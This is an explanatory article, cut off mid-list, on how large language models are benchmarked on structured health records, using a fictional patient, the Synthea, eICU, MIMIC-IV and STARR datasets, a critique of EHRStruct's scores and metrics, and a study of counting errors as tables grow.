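# Testing large language models on structured electronic health records: the clinical tasks, the results and the gap to clinical use

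## What is a structured health record, and how is a language model tested on one?

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient in its computer systems. Part of the file is free text and images, such as doctors' notes, discharge letters and X-rays. The rest is the structured health record, a set of tables with one row for each diagnosis, prescription, blood test or hospital stay. Staff use these tables for care and billing, and researchers use them to study disease and build programs that predict what will happen to a patient.

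Researchers now also test large language models on these tables. A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. People usually search a record database by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language, which few doctors can do. Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025), in *EHRStruct*, find language models appealing because they are flexible and anyone can ask them a question in plain language. But a patient's record is very different from ordinary prose, and can run to thousands of short rows, many of them codes and numbers. Researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well the models handle such records.

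### One patient in four tables

Patient 1042 is a fictional 67-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure who went into hospital twice in the spring of 2024.

**Admissions**

| Patient | Admission | Admitted | Discharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | A1 | 2024-03-02 14:10 | 2024-03-06 11:00 |
| 1042 | A2 | 2024-03-28 09:25 | 2024-04-05 15:30 |

**Diagnoses**

| Admission | ICD-10-CM code | Description |
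|---|---|---|
| A1 | J18.9 | Pneumonia, unspecified organism |
| A1 | E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications |
| A1 | I10 | Essential (primary) hypertension |
| A2 | N17.9 | Acute kidney failure, unspecified |
| A2 | E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications |

**Drugs**

| Admission | Drug | RxNorm code | Dose | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Ceftriaxone | 2193 | 1 g daily | 2024-03-02 | 2024-03-06 |
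| A1 | Metformin | 6809 | 500 mg twice daily | 2024-03-02 | 2024-03-06 |
| A2 | Insulin glargine | 274783 | 10 units nightly | 2024-03-28 | 2024-04-05 |

**Laboratory results**

| Admission | Time | Test | LOINC code | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2024-03-02 15:05 | Haemoglobin A1c | 4548-4 | 8.1 | % |
| A1 | 2024-03-02 15:05 | Creatinine | 2160-0 | 0.9 | mg/dL |
| A1 | 2024-03-05 06:30 | Creatinine | 2160-0 | 1.1 | mg/dL |
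| A2 | 2024-03-28 10:00 | Creatinine | 2160-0 | 2.4 | mg/dL |
| A2 | 2024-03-28 10:00 | Potassium | 2823-3 | | mmol/L |
| A2 | 2024-04-04 06:15 | Creatinine | 2160-0 | 1.2 | mg/dL |

Clinical codes exist because people name things inconsistently. One doctor writes "T2DM" and another writes "type II diabetic", but both patients get the ICD code E11.9, so a program can count them together. ICD covers diagnoses, RxNorm covers drugs and LOINC covers laboratory tests. SNOMED CT covers clinical terms of nearly every kind, so it overlaps with the others. High blood pressure, for example, is I10 in ICD-10-CM, the American edition of ICD, and 38341003 in SNOMED CT. Translation into codes sometimes fails. In the intensive-care database that Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) describe in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, controlled type 2 diabetes maps to E11.9, but "diabetes mellitus"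 alone maps to no ICD code because it doesn't specify the type. Codes can also be wrong. In 2022, MIT, which maintains the MIMIC-IV database, removed the LOINC column from the database's laboratory dictionary after a user reported errors.

The laboratory rows carry the hour of the test, but the diagnosis rows carry only an admission, with no time. In MIMIC-IV, trained coders assign the diagnoses for billing after reading the signed notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). The code N17.9 was therefore not available to anyone on the morning of 28 March. If a test asks for a prediction on that morning but leaves the code in the table, the model is given the answer.

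A lab result means little without its unit. Many European laboratories would report a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL, a sign of poorly working kidneys, as about 212 µmol/L.

The record also has gaps. The potassium value is blank, perhaps because the sample spoiled. Haemoglobin A1c has no row in the second stay, presumably because nobody ordered it. The patient has high blood pressure but no row for a blood pressure drug, which could mean that she takes none, or that she takes one at home and nobody entered it. Rows that are present can also mislead. MIMIC-IV lists the drugs that doctors ordered in one table and the drugs that nurses scanned and gave in another, so a row in the first table doesn't show that the patient received the drug.

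Shared identifiers link the tables. To find out whose creatinine was 2.4, a program follows A2 from the laboratory table to the admissions table and finds patient 1042. Hospitals increasingly exchange data under a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which replaces flat tables with small nested packages, called resources, that point to one another. A sample laboratory resource in MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview* contains a haemoglobin A1c of 6.38%, its LOINC code, the time, a pointer to the patient and a pointer to the visit. The content is much the same as in a table row, but a program has to follow the pointers to assemble the patient's history.

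### Whose records are these?

Real records are confidential, so benchmark builders reuse the few collections they can get. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) lists eight benchmarks for answering questions from structured records, including itself. Four use MIMIC (one of them together with eICU), three use Synthea, and one uses Stanford's STARR.

Synthea is free software from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, that simulates patients from birth to death or the present day. It draws each patient's age, sex and race from census figures, then moves the patient through disease modules, which are flowcharts with probabilities on the branches. Volunteers write the modules from published statistics and care guidelines, and rarer or more complex conditions may have no module. The larger weakness is that the results of care can be unrealistic. *The validity of synthetic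 clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts with the state's real population. The demographics matched well apart from body weight. But no simulated patient had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients, and none with high blood pressure got it under control, compared with about 75% of real patients. Volunteers have added to Synthea since then, so the exact figures may have changed, but a benchmark built on simulated patients is still a more reliable test of whether a model can read a table than of whether it can predict an outcome.

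The eICU database holds the records of real patients, all of them in intensive care. It covers 200,859 stays by 139,367 people in 2014 and 2015 at 208 American hospitals that subscribe to a Philips service in which remote staff help monitor patients. The median age is 65, and about 9% of the stays ended in death in hospital. Because 27% of the hospitals have no rows for drug infusions and 89% have none for microbiology, an empty table may reflect the hospital's record-keeping rather than the patient's care.

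MIMIC comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. The current release, version 3.1 of *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department. The data exclude children and anyone who saw only the hospital's outpatient doctors. To protect privacy, the curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Intervals within one patient's history stay correct, but a question about "today" needs a stated date, so some benchmark questions include an instruction to assume a date such as 31 December 2133.

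STARR, the research repository of Stanford's hospitals, is broader. Stanford Medicine says it covers over 4.3 million patients, primarily from three hospitals. *Compliant Self Service Access to Secondary Use Clinical Data at Stanford Medicine* (Weber, Pallas and colleagues, 2024) describes how it joins records from the adult and children's hospitals. Many of the records contain little data. *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (Datta, Posada and colleagues, 2020) reported that a little over 60% of patients had a diagnosis code and a little over 40% had any drug information. People outside Stanford mostly see small extracts. The best known is EHRSHOT, which Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) released with 6,739 patients and which, unlike MIMIC, follows people beyond emergency and intensive care. Its patients have a lot of medical history, averaging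 about 137 visits and 6,200 coded events each, going by the totals in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025).

The typical real patient in these tests is a seriously ill adult in a large American hospital. The tests include few people who see a family doctor only occasionally or who live outside the United States.

### From rows to a score

A test on patient 1042 begins with a choice of rows. The tester might take all six laboratory results, or only those from the second stay. Next comes serialisation, which means turning the rows into text. The creatinine result of 28 March could become any of these:

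- `A2 | 2024-03-28 10:00 | Creatinine | 2.4 | mg/dL`
- On 28 March 2024 at 10:00, during admission A2, the patient's creatinine was 2.4 mg/dL.
- `(A2) –[has result]→ (Creatinine, 2.4 mg/dL, 2024-03-28 10:00)`

All three formats contain the same facts, but models can score differently on them, so each result applies to a particular combination of model and format. The tester then adds a question. The test is zero-shot if the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples and the model has not been trained on the task. The tester compares the output with the reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. A program can easily check a number or a yes-or-no answer. For freer answers, testers often use a second language model to mark the output. Lee and colleagues used this method, checked 500 of the marks by hand and agreed with 97% of them.

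That procedure assumes that the rows fit into the prompt. Often they don't. In FHIR form the average patient in Lee and colleagues' benchmark takes up about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than even models with large input limits could accept. Benchmarks therefore use three settings, and scores from one say little about the others:

- **The table is in the prompt.** The tester has already found the right rows, and the model only has to read and reason. EHRStruct, a broad benchmark by Yang and colleagues, works this way.
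- **The model queries a database.** It has to find the rows itself, either by translating the question into SQL (text-to-SQL) or as an agent, a model that works in several steps, calling search tools and reading what comes back.
- **The model acts in a record system.** It can change things as well as look them up. In MedAgentBench, which uses STARR data, the tasks include placing orders in a simulated record system.

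### What the questions look like

Most questions in these benchmarks belong to one of seven families. Here is each one, put to patient 1042:

| Family | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | What was her creatinine on 28 March? | 2.4 mg/dL |
| Aggregation | What is her average creatinine over both stays? | 1.4 mg/dL |
| Arithmetic | How much did creatinine rise from the last result of A1 to the first of A2? | 1.3 mg/dL |
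| Code identification | With the descriptions hidden, which condition is I10? | High blood pressure |
| Outcome prediction | On her discharge on 6 March, will she be back within 30 days? | Yes |
| Diagnosis | From the results of 28 March and the earlier stay, does she have acute kidney failure? | Yes |
| Treatment selection | Which glucose-lowering drug should she get in A2? | Insulin glargine |

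Yang and colleagues call tasks like the first three data-driven, because the table alone is enough to answer them. The other four, which they call knowledge-driven, also require medical knowledge. Choosing insulin, for example, requires knowing that doctors usually withhold metformin when the kidneys fail, a fact that is not in the tables.

The reference answers also vary in reliability. Anyone can recompute the average of 0.9, 1.1, 2.4 and 1.2. The answer to the readmission question comes from the later record, which shows that she returned after 22 days, so the tester has to hide everything after 6 March from the model. That answer also depends on the cutoff. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses 30 days for readmission and seven days for a long stay, so her eight-day second stay just counts as long. For diagnosis and treatment,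 the reference is usually what the staff entered, which may be incomplete or only one of several reasonable choices.

### Accuracy, AUROC and the measures between

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It suits lookups and sums, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a model has to predict which of 100 discharged patients will return within 30 days, and 10 of them do.

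| | Model answers "will return" | Model answers "will not return" |
|---|---|---|
| Returned (10) | 6 | 4 |
| Did not return (90) | 9 | 81 |

The model is right about 6 + 81 = 87 of the 100 patients, an accuracy of 87%. A program that always answers "will not return" has an accuracy of 90%, but it is useless because it never identifies a patient who will return. Sensitivity and specificity measure performance on the two groups separately. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model identifies, here 6 of the 10 patients who return, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients that it correctly rules out, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, here 75%. The program that always answers "will not return" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

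AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one patient who returned and one who did not. In 6 × 81 = 486 pairs, the model answered "will return" only for the patient who returned. In 4 × 9 = 36, it answered "will return" only for the patient who did not. In the remaining 378, it gave both patients the same answer, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (486 + 189) / 900 = 0.75, which equals the balanced accuracy. Yang and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they report an AUROC for models that answer only yes or no.

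Most prediction programs instead give a graded risk, such as 0.31 for one patient and 0.12 for another, which breaks the ties. If the model in the example gave graded risks and ranked the right patient higher in 300 of the 378 tied pairs, its AUROC would be (486 + 300) / 900, or about 0.87, even though its yes-or-no answers at the original cut-off would be the same. An AUROC from yes-or-no answers therefore can't be fairly compared with one from graded risks.

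## How does one broad benchmark, EHRStruct, test models on patient tables?

EHRStruct has questions from all seven families, so it shows how one set of design choices affects each of them. Yang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published it in March 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference, with results for 20 language models. They conclude that models do much better at table work than at tasks that need medical knowledge, and that general models beat medical ones. The scores do differ in these ways, but a doctor could hardly answer some of the sample medical questions from the tables supplied, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between table work and medical tasks comes from the models.

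### Eleven tasks and 2,200 questions

Yang and colleagues sort their tasks along two axes. The first separates data-driven tasks (D) from knowledge-driven tasks (K). The second separates "understanding" tasks (U), where the answer is already in the table, from "reasoning" tasks (R), where the model has to calculate, combine or infer something. The reasoning tasks are not always harder. The best model scored 100% on two of them but 58% on one of the understanding tasks.

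| Category | Task | Sample question, Synthea | Sample question, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | D-U1 | Which white patients earn over 30,000? | Which American women over 60 died? |
| Information retrieval | D-U2 | Which women earn under 20,000? | Which white men under 90 left alive? |
| Data aggregation | D-R1 | How many pain scores does the patient have? | How many temperature readings? |
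| Data aggregation | D-R2 | What is the average pain score? | What is the average temperature? |
| Data aggregation | D-R3 | What do the pain scores add up to? | What do the temperatures add up to? |
| Arithmetic | D-R4 | What is income minus healthcare costs? | How much did the patient's weight change? |
| Arithmetic | D-R5 | What is income plus healthcare costs? | What was the total charge for the stay? |
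| Clinical identification | K-U1 | Do these SNOMED codes point to diabetes? | Do these SNOMED codes include asthma? |
| Diagnostic assessment | K-R1 | Will the patient die during the simulation? | Did the patient die in hospital? |
| Diagnostic assessment | K-R2 | Does the patient have viral pharyngitis (a sore throat)? | Which of ten diseases does the patient have? |
| Treatment planning | K-R3 | Is penicillin appropriate? | Which of ten drugs should the patient get? |

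Each task has 100 questions from Synthea, the patient simulator, and 100 from eICU, the intensive-care database. The work under one task code can differ between the two sources. For example, K-R3 requires one yes-or-no answer in the Synthea sample and ten in the eICU sample, so a difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of using real rather than simulated data.

A computer scientist proposed the tasks based on earlier papers, and a medical expert reviewed them. The two then picked suitable tables and rows, and GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from them. Medical reviewers checked whether the answers were correct and plausible, and technical reviewers checked whether the questions fitted the task. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers disagreed or how many question-answer pairs they rejected.

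The source of the reference answers matters a lot for penicillin but hardly at all for the sums, which anyone can recompute. Based on the description of the method, the penicillin answer could be either what the simulated patient received or what GPT-4o suggested and a reviewer found plausible. In the second case, a model's score would partly measure how often it agrees with GPT-4o.

The main test is zero-shot, with the table in the prompt and one reply per question. Most of the sample prompts include "Do NOT explain", so the model can't write out its working in the reply. This makes arithmetic harder, because language models usually calculate better when they write down intermediate steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model in the test, can write these steps in hidden text before it replies. Yang and colleagues don't report whether they left this feature on, but it could account for part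 of Gemini's lead.

### Scores by task

The next table gives accuracy in percent for the data-driven tasks and AUROC, multiplied by 100, for the knowledge-driven ones. Each cell lists the Synthea result first, then the eICU result. Yang and colleagues use a cross to mark "no valid output".

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Best of 6 DeepSeek and Qwen models (Synthea only) | Best of 9 medical models |
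|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-U1 filter (above) | 6 / 36 | 79 / 62 | 29 / 53 | 64 / 34 | 98 / 95 | 72 | 13 / 21 |
| D-U2 filter (below) | 15 / 5 | 51 / 52 | 34 / 27 | 43 / 39 | 58 / 84 | 41 | 16 / × |
| D-R1 count | 14 / 6 | 52 / 52 | 32 / 37 | 21 / 35 | 92 / 95 | 27 | 20 / 11 |
| D-R2 average | 18 / 36 | 56 / 67 | 41 / 63 | 30 / 83 | 82 / 47 | 51 | 28 / 27 |
| D-R3 sum | 7 / 2 | 48 / 36 | 21 / 25 | 24 / 24 | 83 / 36 | 20 | 15 / 3 |
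| D-R4 subtract | 7 / 21 | 70 / 96 | 19 / 74 | 54 / 59 | 100 / 97 | 72 | 33 / 3 |
| D-R5 add | 24 / 3 | 84 / 11 | 16 / 15 | 67 / 45 | 100 / 53 | 90 | 25 / × |
| K-U1 codes | × / × | 55 / 50.7 | × / × | 52 / × | × / 53.2 | 51 | × / × |
| K-R1 death | 58.1 / 52.9 | 55.6 / 63.3 | 55.6 / × | 57.7 / 57.6 | 58.7 / 61.1 | 58.3 | × / × |
| K-R2 disease | 55.4 / 55.8 | 53.2 / 56 | × / 56.1 | 56.2 / 57.2 | 54.1 / 60.3 | 51 | × / × |
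| K-R3 drugs | 52.9 / 55.8 | 51 / 61.4 | × / × | 51.6 / 59.9 | × / 62.1 | 52.2 | × / × |

The DeepSeek and Qwen column leaves out eICU because the published eICU results for those six models look like a copying error. All four Qwen rows are identical in the two datasets' tables, and each DeepSeek row differs in only two of its 11 cells. The datasets have different questions, so the Qwen models can't have produced 29 identical scores by chance. Yang and colleagues report "highly consistent performance patterns" across the datasets, but these six rows aren't evidence of that. The GPT, Gemini and medical-model rows do differ between the tables.

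None of the medical models made the top three on any task. Yang and colleagues think this is because they were trained on free text, such as journal articles and discharge summaries, and saw few tables. But these models are also older and mostly smaller. All nine date from 2023 or 2024, and six have 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer. A fairer comparison is between Qwen-72B, a general model, and CancerLLM, a medical model that the paper lists at 70 billion parameters. Qwen-72B still won six of the seven data-driven tasks on Synthea, but only by 4 to 20 points, whereas Gemini 2.5 beat CancerLLM by 42 to 88 points on the same seven. Most of the gap between the medical models and the top general models therefore probably has little to do with medical training.

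With 100 questions, chance also affects the scores. For a model that gets about half of them right, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 10 points either way. On the second Synthea filter task, GPT-4.1's 51 and Gemini 2.5's 58 could easily rank in the opposite order on a new set of questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which requires many independent questions, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it on small benchmarks. For a perfect score, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a model that is wrong on 3% of such questions would still get all 100 right about one time in 20.

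### The total of a patient's temperatures

On Synthea, Gemini 2.5 scored between 82 and 100 on every counting, averaging, summing and arithmetic task. On eICU, both Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 scored 36 on sums. In the sample question, the model has to add up one patient's temperatures (36.4, 37.2, 36.9 and 37.1) to get 147.6 degrees, a total that hospitals have no use for.

The sum also leaves much less room for error than the average. An error of 0.1 makes the sum wrong, but 147.7 divided by four still rounds to 36.9. Since most temperatures are near 37, even a guess at the average will often be close. This could be why Gemini 2.0 scored 83 on averages and only 24 on sums, although a model needs the sum to work out the average. It doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5, which counted the readings correctly 95% of the time, scored only 47 on averages.

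Some of the printed eICU questions have no definite answer. In the weight question, the model has to state "how much did their weight change" without being told which patient is meant, and the table lists five, with changes of −2.1, +1.3, −3.1, 0 and +4.6 kg. GPT-4.1 scored 96 on this task, so most of the real questions must have identified the patient, and the printed example is probably missing a line.

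The question about charges has more serious problems. It also doesn't name a patient, one of the four patients has two rows for two visits, and it's unclear whether the total should include the tax listed in a separate column. GPT-4.1 scored 84 on the Synthea additions but 11 here. The unclear question is a more likely explanation for the drop than a sudden loss of the ability to add.

The samples are limited evidence because some of them aren't raw extracts from the databases. The eICU sample for the asthma question contains dates from 2018 to 2020, but eICU covers stays in 2014 and 2015. The sample tables are also short, and the real ones are presumably longer. DeepSeek-V3 got only 8% of the Synthea counting questions right, which would be hard to believe if the tables had only seven rows.

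### What an AUROC of 58 can hide

For the knowledge-driven tasks, Yang and colleagues chose AUROC because medical data often have far more negative cases than positive ones. Their models answer only yes or no, so the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy, as it did in the readmission example. This is true for any sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*. To see why, suppose we pick one random patient who died and one who survived.

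- The model ranks the pair correctly if it answers yes for the patient who died and no for the survivor. The probability is *s* × *c*.
- It ties if it gives both the same answer. The probability is *s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*c*.

With ties counted as half again:

AUROC = *sc* + ½[*s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*c*] = (*s* + *c*) / 2

The products cancel, leaving the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off, leads to the same result. A yes-or-no model gives only one point, which straight lines join to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the area under these lines is (*s* + *c*) / 2. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, calls this area potentially misleading as a measure of yes-or-no models.

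A score based on yes-or-no answers depends partly on how readily the model answers yes. Suppose a model gives graded risks with an AUROC of 0.80, and the risks for patients who died and those who survived form two bell curves of equal width. With the cut-off halfway between the curves, its yes-or-no answers have a balanced accuracy of 0.72. With a stricter cut-off that raises a false alarm for only 2% of survivors, it catches about 19% of the deaths and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.59, even though it ranks patients equally well. So EHRStruct's 58.7 for Gemini 2.5 on deaths doesn't show that it ranks patients worse than a conventional risk model with a published AUROC of 0.80. To compare them, a tester would need graded risks from both, or yes-or-no answers from both at a stated cut-off.

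The Synthea death scores suggest that the models rarely predicted death. The values 52.8, 55.6 and 58.3 recur across different models and input formats. A test with 18 deaths among 100 patients would give exactly these scores if a model predicted death for one, two or three patients and was right each time. With three, the sensitivity is 3/18 and the specificity is 100%, so their mean is 58.3%. Gemini 2.5's score of 58.7 fits four deaths caught and four false alarms. This is only an inference, because Yang and colleagues don't publish the number of deaths.

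If it is right, "slightly above chance" hides both a strength and a weakness in the scores. The three patients the model predicted would die all did. Picking three patients at random would give that result only about once in 200 tries, so it was probably not just luck. But the model missed 15 of the 18 deaths. Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would have shown both results. The 10-point margin doesn't apply here either. With 18 deaths, it grows to about 13 points for a model that answers yes half the time, and shrinks for one that rarely answers yes.

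### What do the crosses cover?

No AUROC in the Synthea table is below 51. The larger table for the four input formats has 72 AUROC values, the lowest of which is 50.7, and 104 crosses. Models that score close to chance should sometimes fall below 50 by bad luck, so some of the crosses probably stand for scores below 50.

Other details in the paper support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues write that the AUROC scores of Med42-70B, a medical model, "remain below 50", but its row has only crosses for those tasks. They also report that fine-tuning raised Qwen-7B's death and disease scores by more than two points over a baseline, but the baseline scores are shown only as crosses. Gemini 2.5 has a cross for penicillin with plain text, but it scored 51.6 and 51.0 on the same questions in two other formats. Such a capable model would probably be able to write "Recommend: 0". DeepSeek-V3's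 penicillin result is a cross in one table and 56.4 in another, though the conditions should be the same.

A model that answers "0" for every patient gives valid output and has an AUROC of 50. If the table shows such results as crosses, Yang and colleagues are wrong to describe the medical models as "largely non-functional" on these tasks, because some may have failed to answer in the right format while others answered "0" every time. The printed scores would also look better than the full set, because the unlucky results would be missing. In the data-driven columns, where the lowest printed score is 1, a cross may likewise mean zero correct answers.

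### Medical questions without the medical facts

In the Synthea death question, the model has to predict whether a patient will "die during the simulation". The sample patient is a homeless, unemployed smoker who feels hopeless and sleeps badly. Synthea follows each patient until death or the present day, so the answer depends heavily on when the patient was born, but the sample table has no age or date of birth. The question also lacks the time limit a doctor would need, such as 30 days or one year. Even a correct answer would mostly reflect how the software works. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark built from medical teaching material, questions more broadly whether records generated by rules are complex enough to test the strongest models.

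The sore-throat question has a similar flaw. Its table lists 16 measurements, from body height to platelet count, but no temperature, white cell count or throat findings. The penicillin question does include a fever of 39.1 °C, a red throat and a frequent cough, but a doctor would still want a test for streptococcus and would ask about allergies.

The eICU question about death is fair because the table includes blood results, such as a creatinine of 3.6, and the records show whether the patient died in hospital. GPT-4.1 scored 63.3 on this task and 55.6 on the Synthea version, and Gemini 2.5 scored 61.1 and 58.7. Better questions may explain the higher eICU scores, although differences of this size could also be chance. The eICU samples for diseases and drugs lack the lists of ten items that the model is supposed to judge. The real prompts presumably included them, since a model couldn't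 otherwise know what its ten answers referred to.

The code question is also answerable, but it mainly tests whether a model has memorized that 44054006 stands for type 2 diabetes, which a hospital computer can look up instantly. No model scored above 55 with plain text.

### Formats, worked examples and extra training

Yang and colleagues converted the Synthea tables into four text formats: plain text with vertical bars, LaTeX table code, a graph-like list of linked facts, and ordinary sentences. Compared with plain text, sentences raised the subtraction and addition scores of nine of the 11 general models, all except GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Qwen-72B rose from 29 to 64 on addition. Gemini 2.5 dropped from 100 to 76 on subtraction and from 100 to 77 on addition, though it gained three to six points on counts, averages and sums. These results are nearly the reverse of the paper's conclusion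 that sentences help with data-driven reasoning, "especially for strong models".

EHRStruct also recommends the graph format for filtering. That format raised Gemini 1.5's score from 29 to 39 on the first filter task but lowered DeepSeek-V2.5's from 72 to 26. No format helped consistently with medical questions. Anyone planning to use a particular model would have to test the formats on it.

Worked examples in the prompt generally helped the three Gemini models, and most of the gain came from the first example. The models often scored slightly lower with five examples than with three. Yang and colleagues suggest overfitting, but prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. With 100 questions, a slight drop may also be noise.

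EHRStruct also tested fine-tuning, which does change the parameters, by training Qwen-7B on 30 examples per task. Training on all tasks together beat training on each task separately, which EHRStruct attributes to patterns the tasks share. A simpler explanation is that the joint model got more training. With 10% of the examples held back, batches of eight and three passes through the data, a model trained on one task gets about 12 parameter updates. If the joint run used all 330 examples, it got about 114. A fair comparison would give both the same number of updates.

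### EHRMaster

Yang and colleagues also built EHRMaster, a method that has a model work in three steps. For a question about the cost of a hospital stay, the model first writes a plan in ordinary language to find the stay, find its bills and add them up. It then replaces the loose terms in the plan with the exact column names and values in the table. Finally, it either writes Python code for an interpreter to run or reasons in words, depending on which suits the task.

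Code helps a lot with table work. Gemini 1.5 alone scored 21 on the Synthea sums and 16 on additions. With EHRMaster, which uses code, it scored 94 and 100, apparently on the same questions.

Yang and colleagues write that EHRMaster "consistently achieves perfect scores across Gemini models" on data-driven tasks. They report 21 scores for these tasks, covering seven tasks on each of three Gemini models, and nine of the scores are 100. Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 each have four scores of 100 and none below 94. Gemini 2.0 has one score of 100, and its lowest is 80. Gemini 2.0 did worse with EHRMaster than with the best earlier method on subtraction (80 against 90) and addition (87 against 94).

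On the knowledge-driven tasks, EHRMaster beat the earlier methods in eight of 12 comparisons, mostly by four points or less. The two large gains were on the drug task, where Gemini 2.5 rose from 58.4 to 69.2, and on the code task, where Gemini 1.5 rose from 57 to 89. Oddly, the newer models did much worse on the code task, with 67 for Gemini 2.0 and 60 for Gemini 2.5.

The comparison also favours EHRMaster for a reason unrelated to code. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate planning instruction for each combination of their two axes, so the method is given the kind of task in advance. The worked examples in the instruction for medical reasoning cover death during the simulation, acute viral pharyngitis and penicillin, and they match the sample test questions almost word for word. They show the model what evidence to look for, though not the answers for particular patients. The example in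 the instruction for code questions even includes the SNOMED code for prediabetes. Testing EHRMaster on tasks its designers hadn't seen would show how much of the gain remains.

### Scores from older models

The tested models date from 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 2025 (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and by late 2026 all of them are several generations old. Nobody appears to have published EHRStruct results for a newer model, and the leaderboard on the project page lists only the Synthea scores from the paper.

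Results on other benchmarks suggest that the table-work scores are out of date. *EHR-Complex* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for recent models on older tests of record use. The same models struggled with its own 52,000 or so tasks, which require searches across the 31 tables of MIMIC-IV. EHRStruct's filters and sums are much closer in difficulty to the older tests, since the right table is already in the prompt, and Gemini 2.5 had already reached 100 on two of the tasks. It's harder to guess how a newer model would do on the knowledge-driven questions. It might recall more SNOMED codes, but it still couldn't identify a sore throat from a table that lists only heights, weights and platelet counts.

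## Can models look up, count and calculate when the data are in front of them?

Current models are good at looking up single values but less reliable at counting and calculating, unless they reason step by step or write a program. EHRStruct gives one score per task regardless of table size, so it can't show how quickly mistakes build up as a table grows. Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied table size in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*.

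### Counting emergency visits

Klang and colleagues randomly sampled 50,000 emergency visits from the 407,080 they extracted for 2024 from Mount Sinai's seven New York hospitals. From this sample they drew small tables, with one visit per row. Each table had 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 rows and 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 columns, and they made 50 tables for each of the 25 combinations. In the counting task, the model must count the rows that meet one condition, such as arrival by ambulance. In the filtering task, several conditions apply at once, and at least one of them excludes patients. For example, a question might ask for urgent cases that arrived by ambulance, excluding patients who stayed in hospital.

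With a direct prompt, the model gives only a number. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it writes out its reasoning first. With a tool prompt, it writes Python code, which the testers then run on the data. The nine models received 32,950 queries in total, of which only 450 used the tool prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent for the direct and chain-of-thought prompts.

| Model | Counting, direct | Counting, with reasoning | Filtering, direct | Filtering, with reasoning |
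|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 77.6 | 49.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4 | 70.4 | 46.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.0 | 72.3 | 35.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1 | 42.4 | 21.9 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 63.3 | – | 60.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.0 | – | 28.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.4 | – | 20.3 | – |

The DeepSeek models reason by default before they answer, so Klang and colleagues gave them only the direct prompt. Two of the nine models are missing. At least 96% of Llama-3.1-8B's direct answers were not in the required format, and the paper's accuracy table has no row for the largest DeepSeek model. Each score is based on 1,250 tables, so the margin of error is under three points, compared with ten for EHRStruct.

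Reasoning raised GPT-4o's filtering score from 49.4% to 77.4%. It helped Llama-3.3-70B even more, raising its score to 85.8%, the best in the table, although the paper describes GPT-4o as the strongest model. Llama did better at filtering than at counting, which is odd because filtering involves more conditions. Perhaps strict conditions leave fewer matching rows, so the model has less to add up. If many of the right answers were 0, a program that always answered 0 would also have scored well. Klang and colleagues don't report that baseline.

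### Why do extra rows hurt more than extra columns?

With reasoning, GPT-4o got about 95% of the smallest tables right and fewer than 60% of the larger ones. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from about 80% to below 20%. Adding columns lowered the scores only slightly.

A table with 5 rows and 25 columns has 125 cells, and so does one with 25 rows and 5 columns. But the first requires five decisions about whether a row counts, and the second requires 25. One wrong decision usually spoils the total. If a model judges each row correctly with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, it gets a table of *n* rows right with probability *p*ⁿ:

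- With *p* = 0.99, it gets 95% of five-row tables right (0.99⁵) and 78% of 25-row tables (0.99²⁵).
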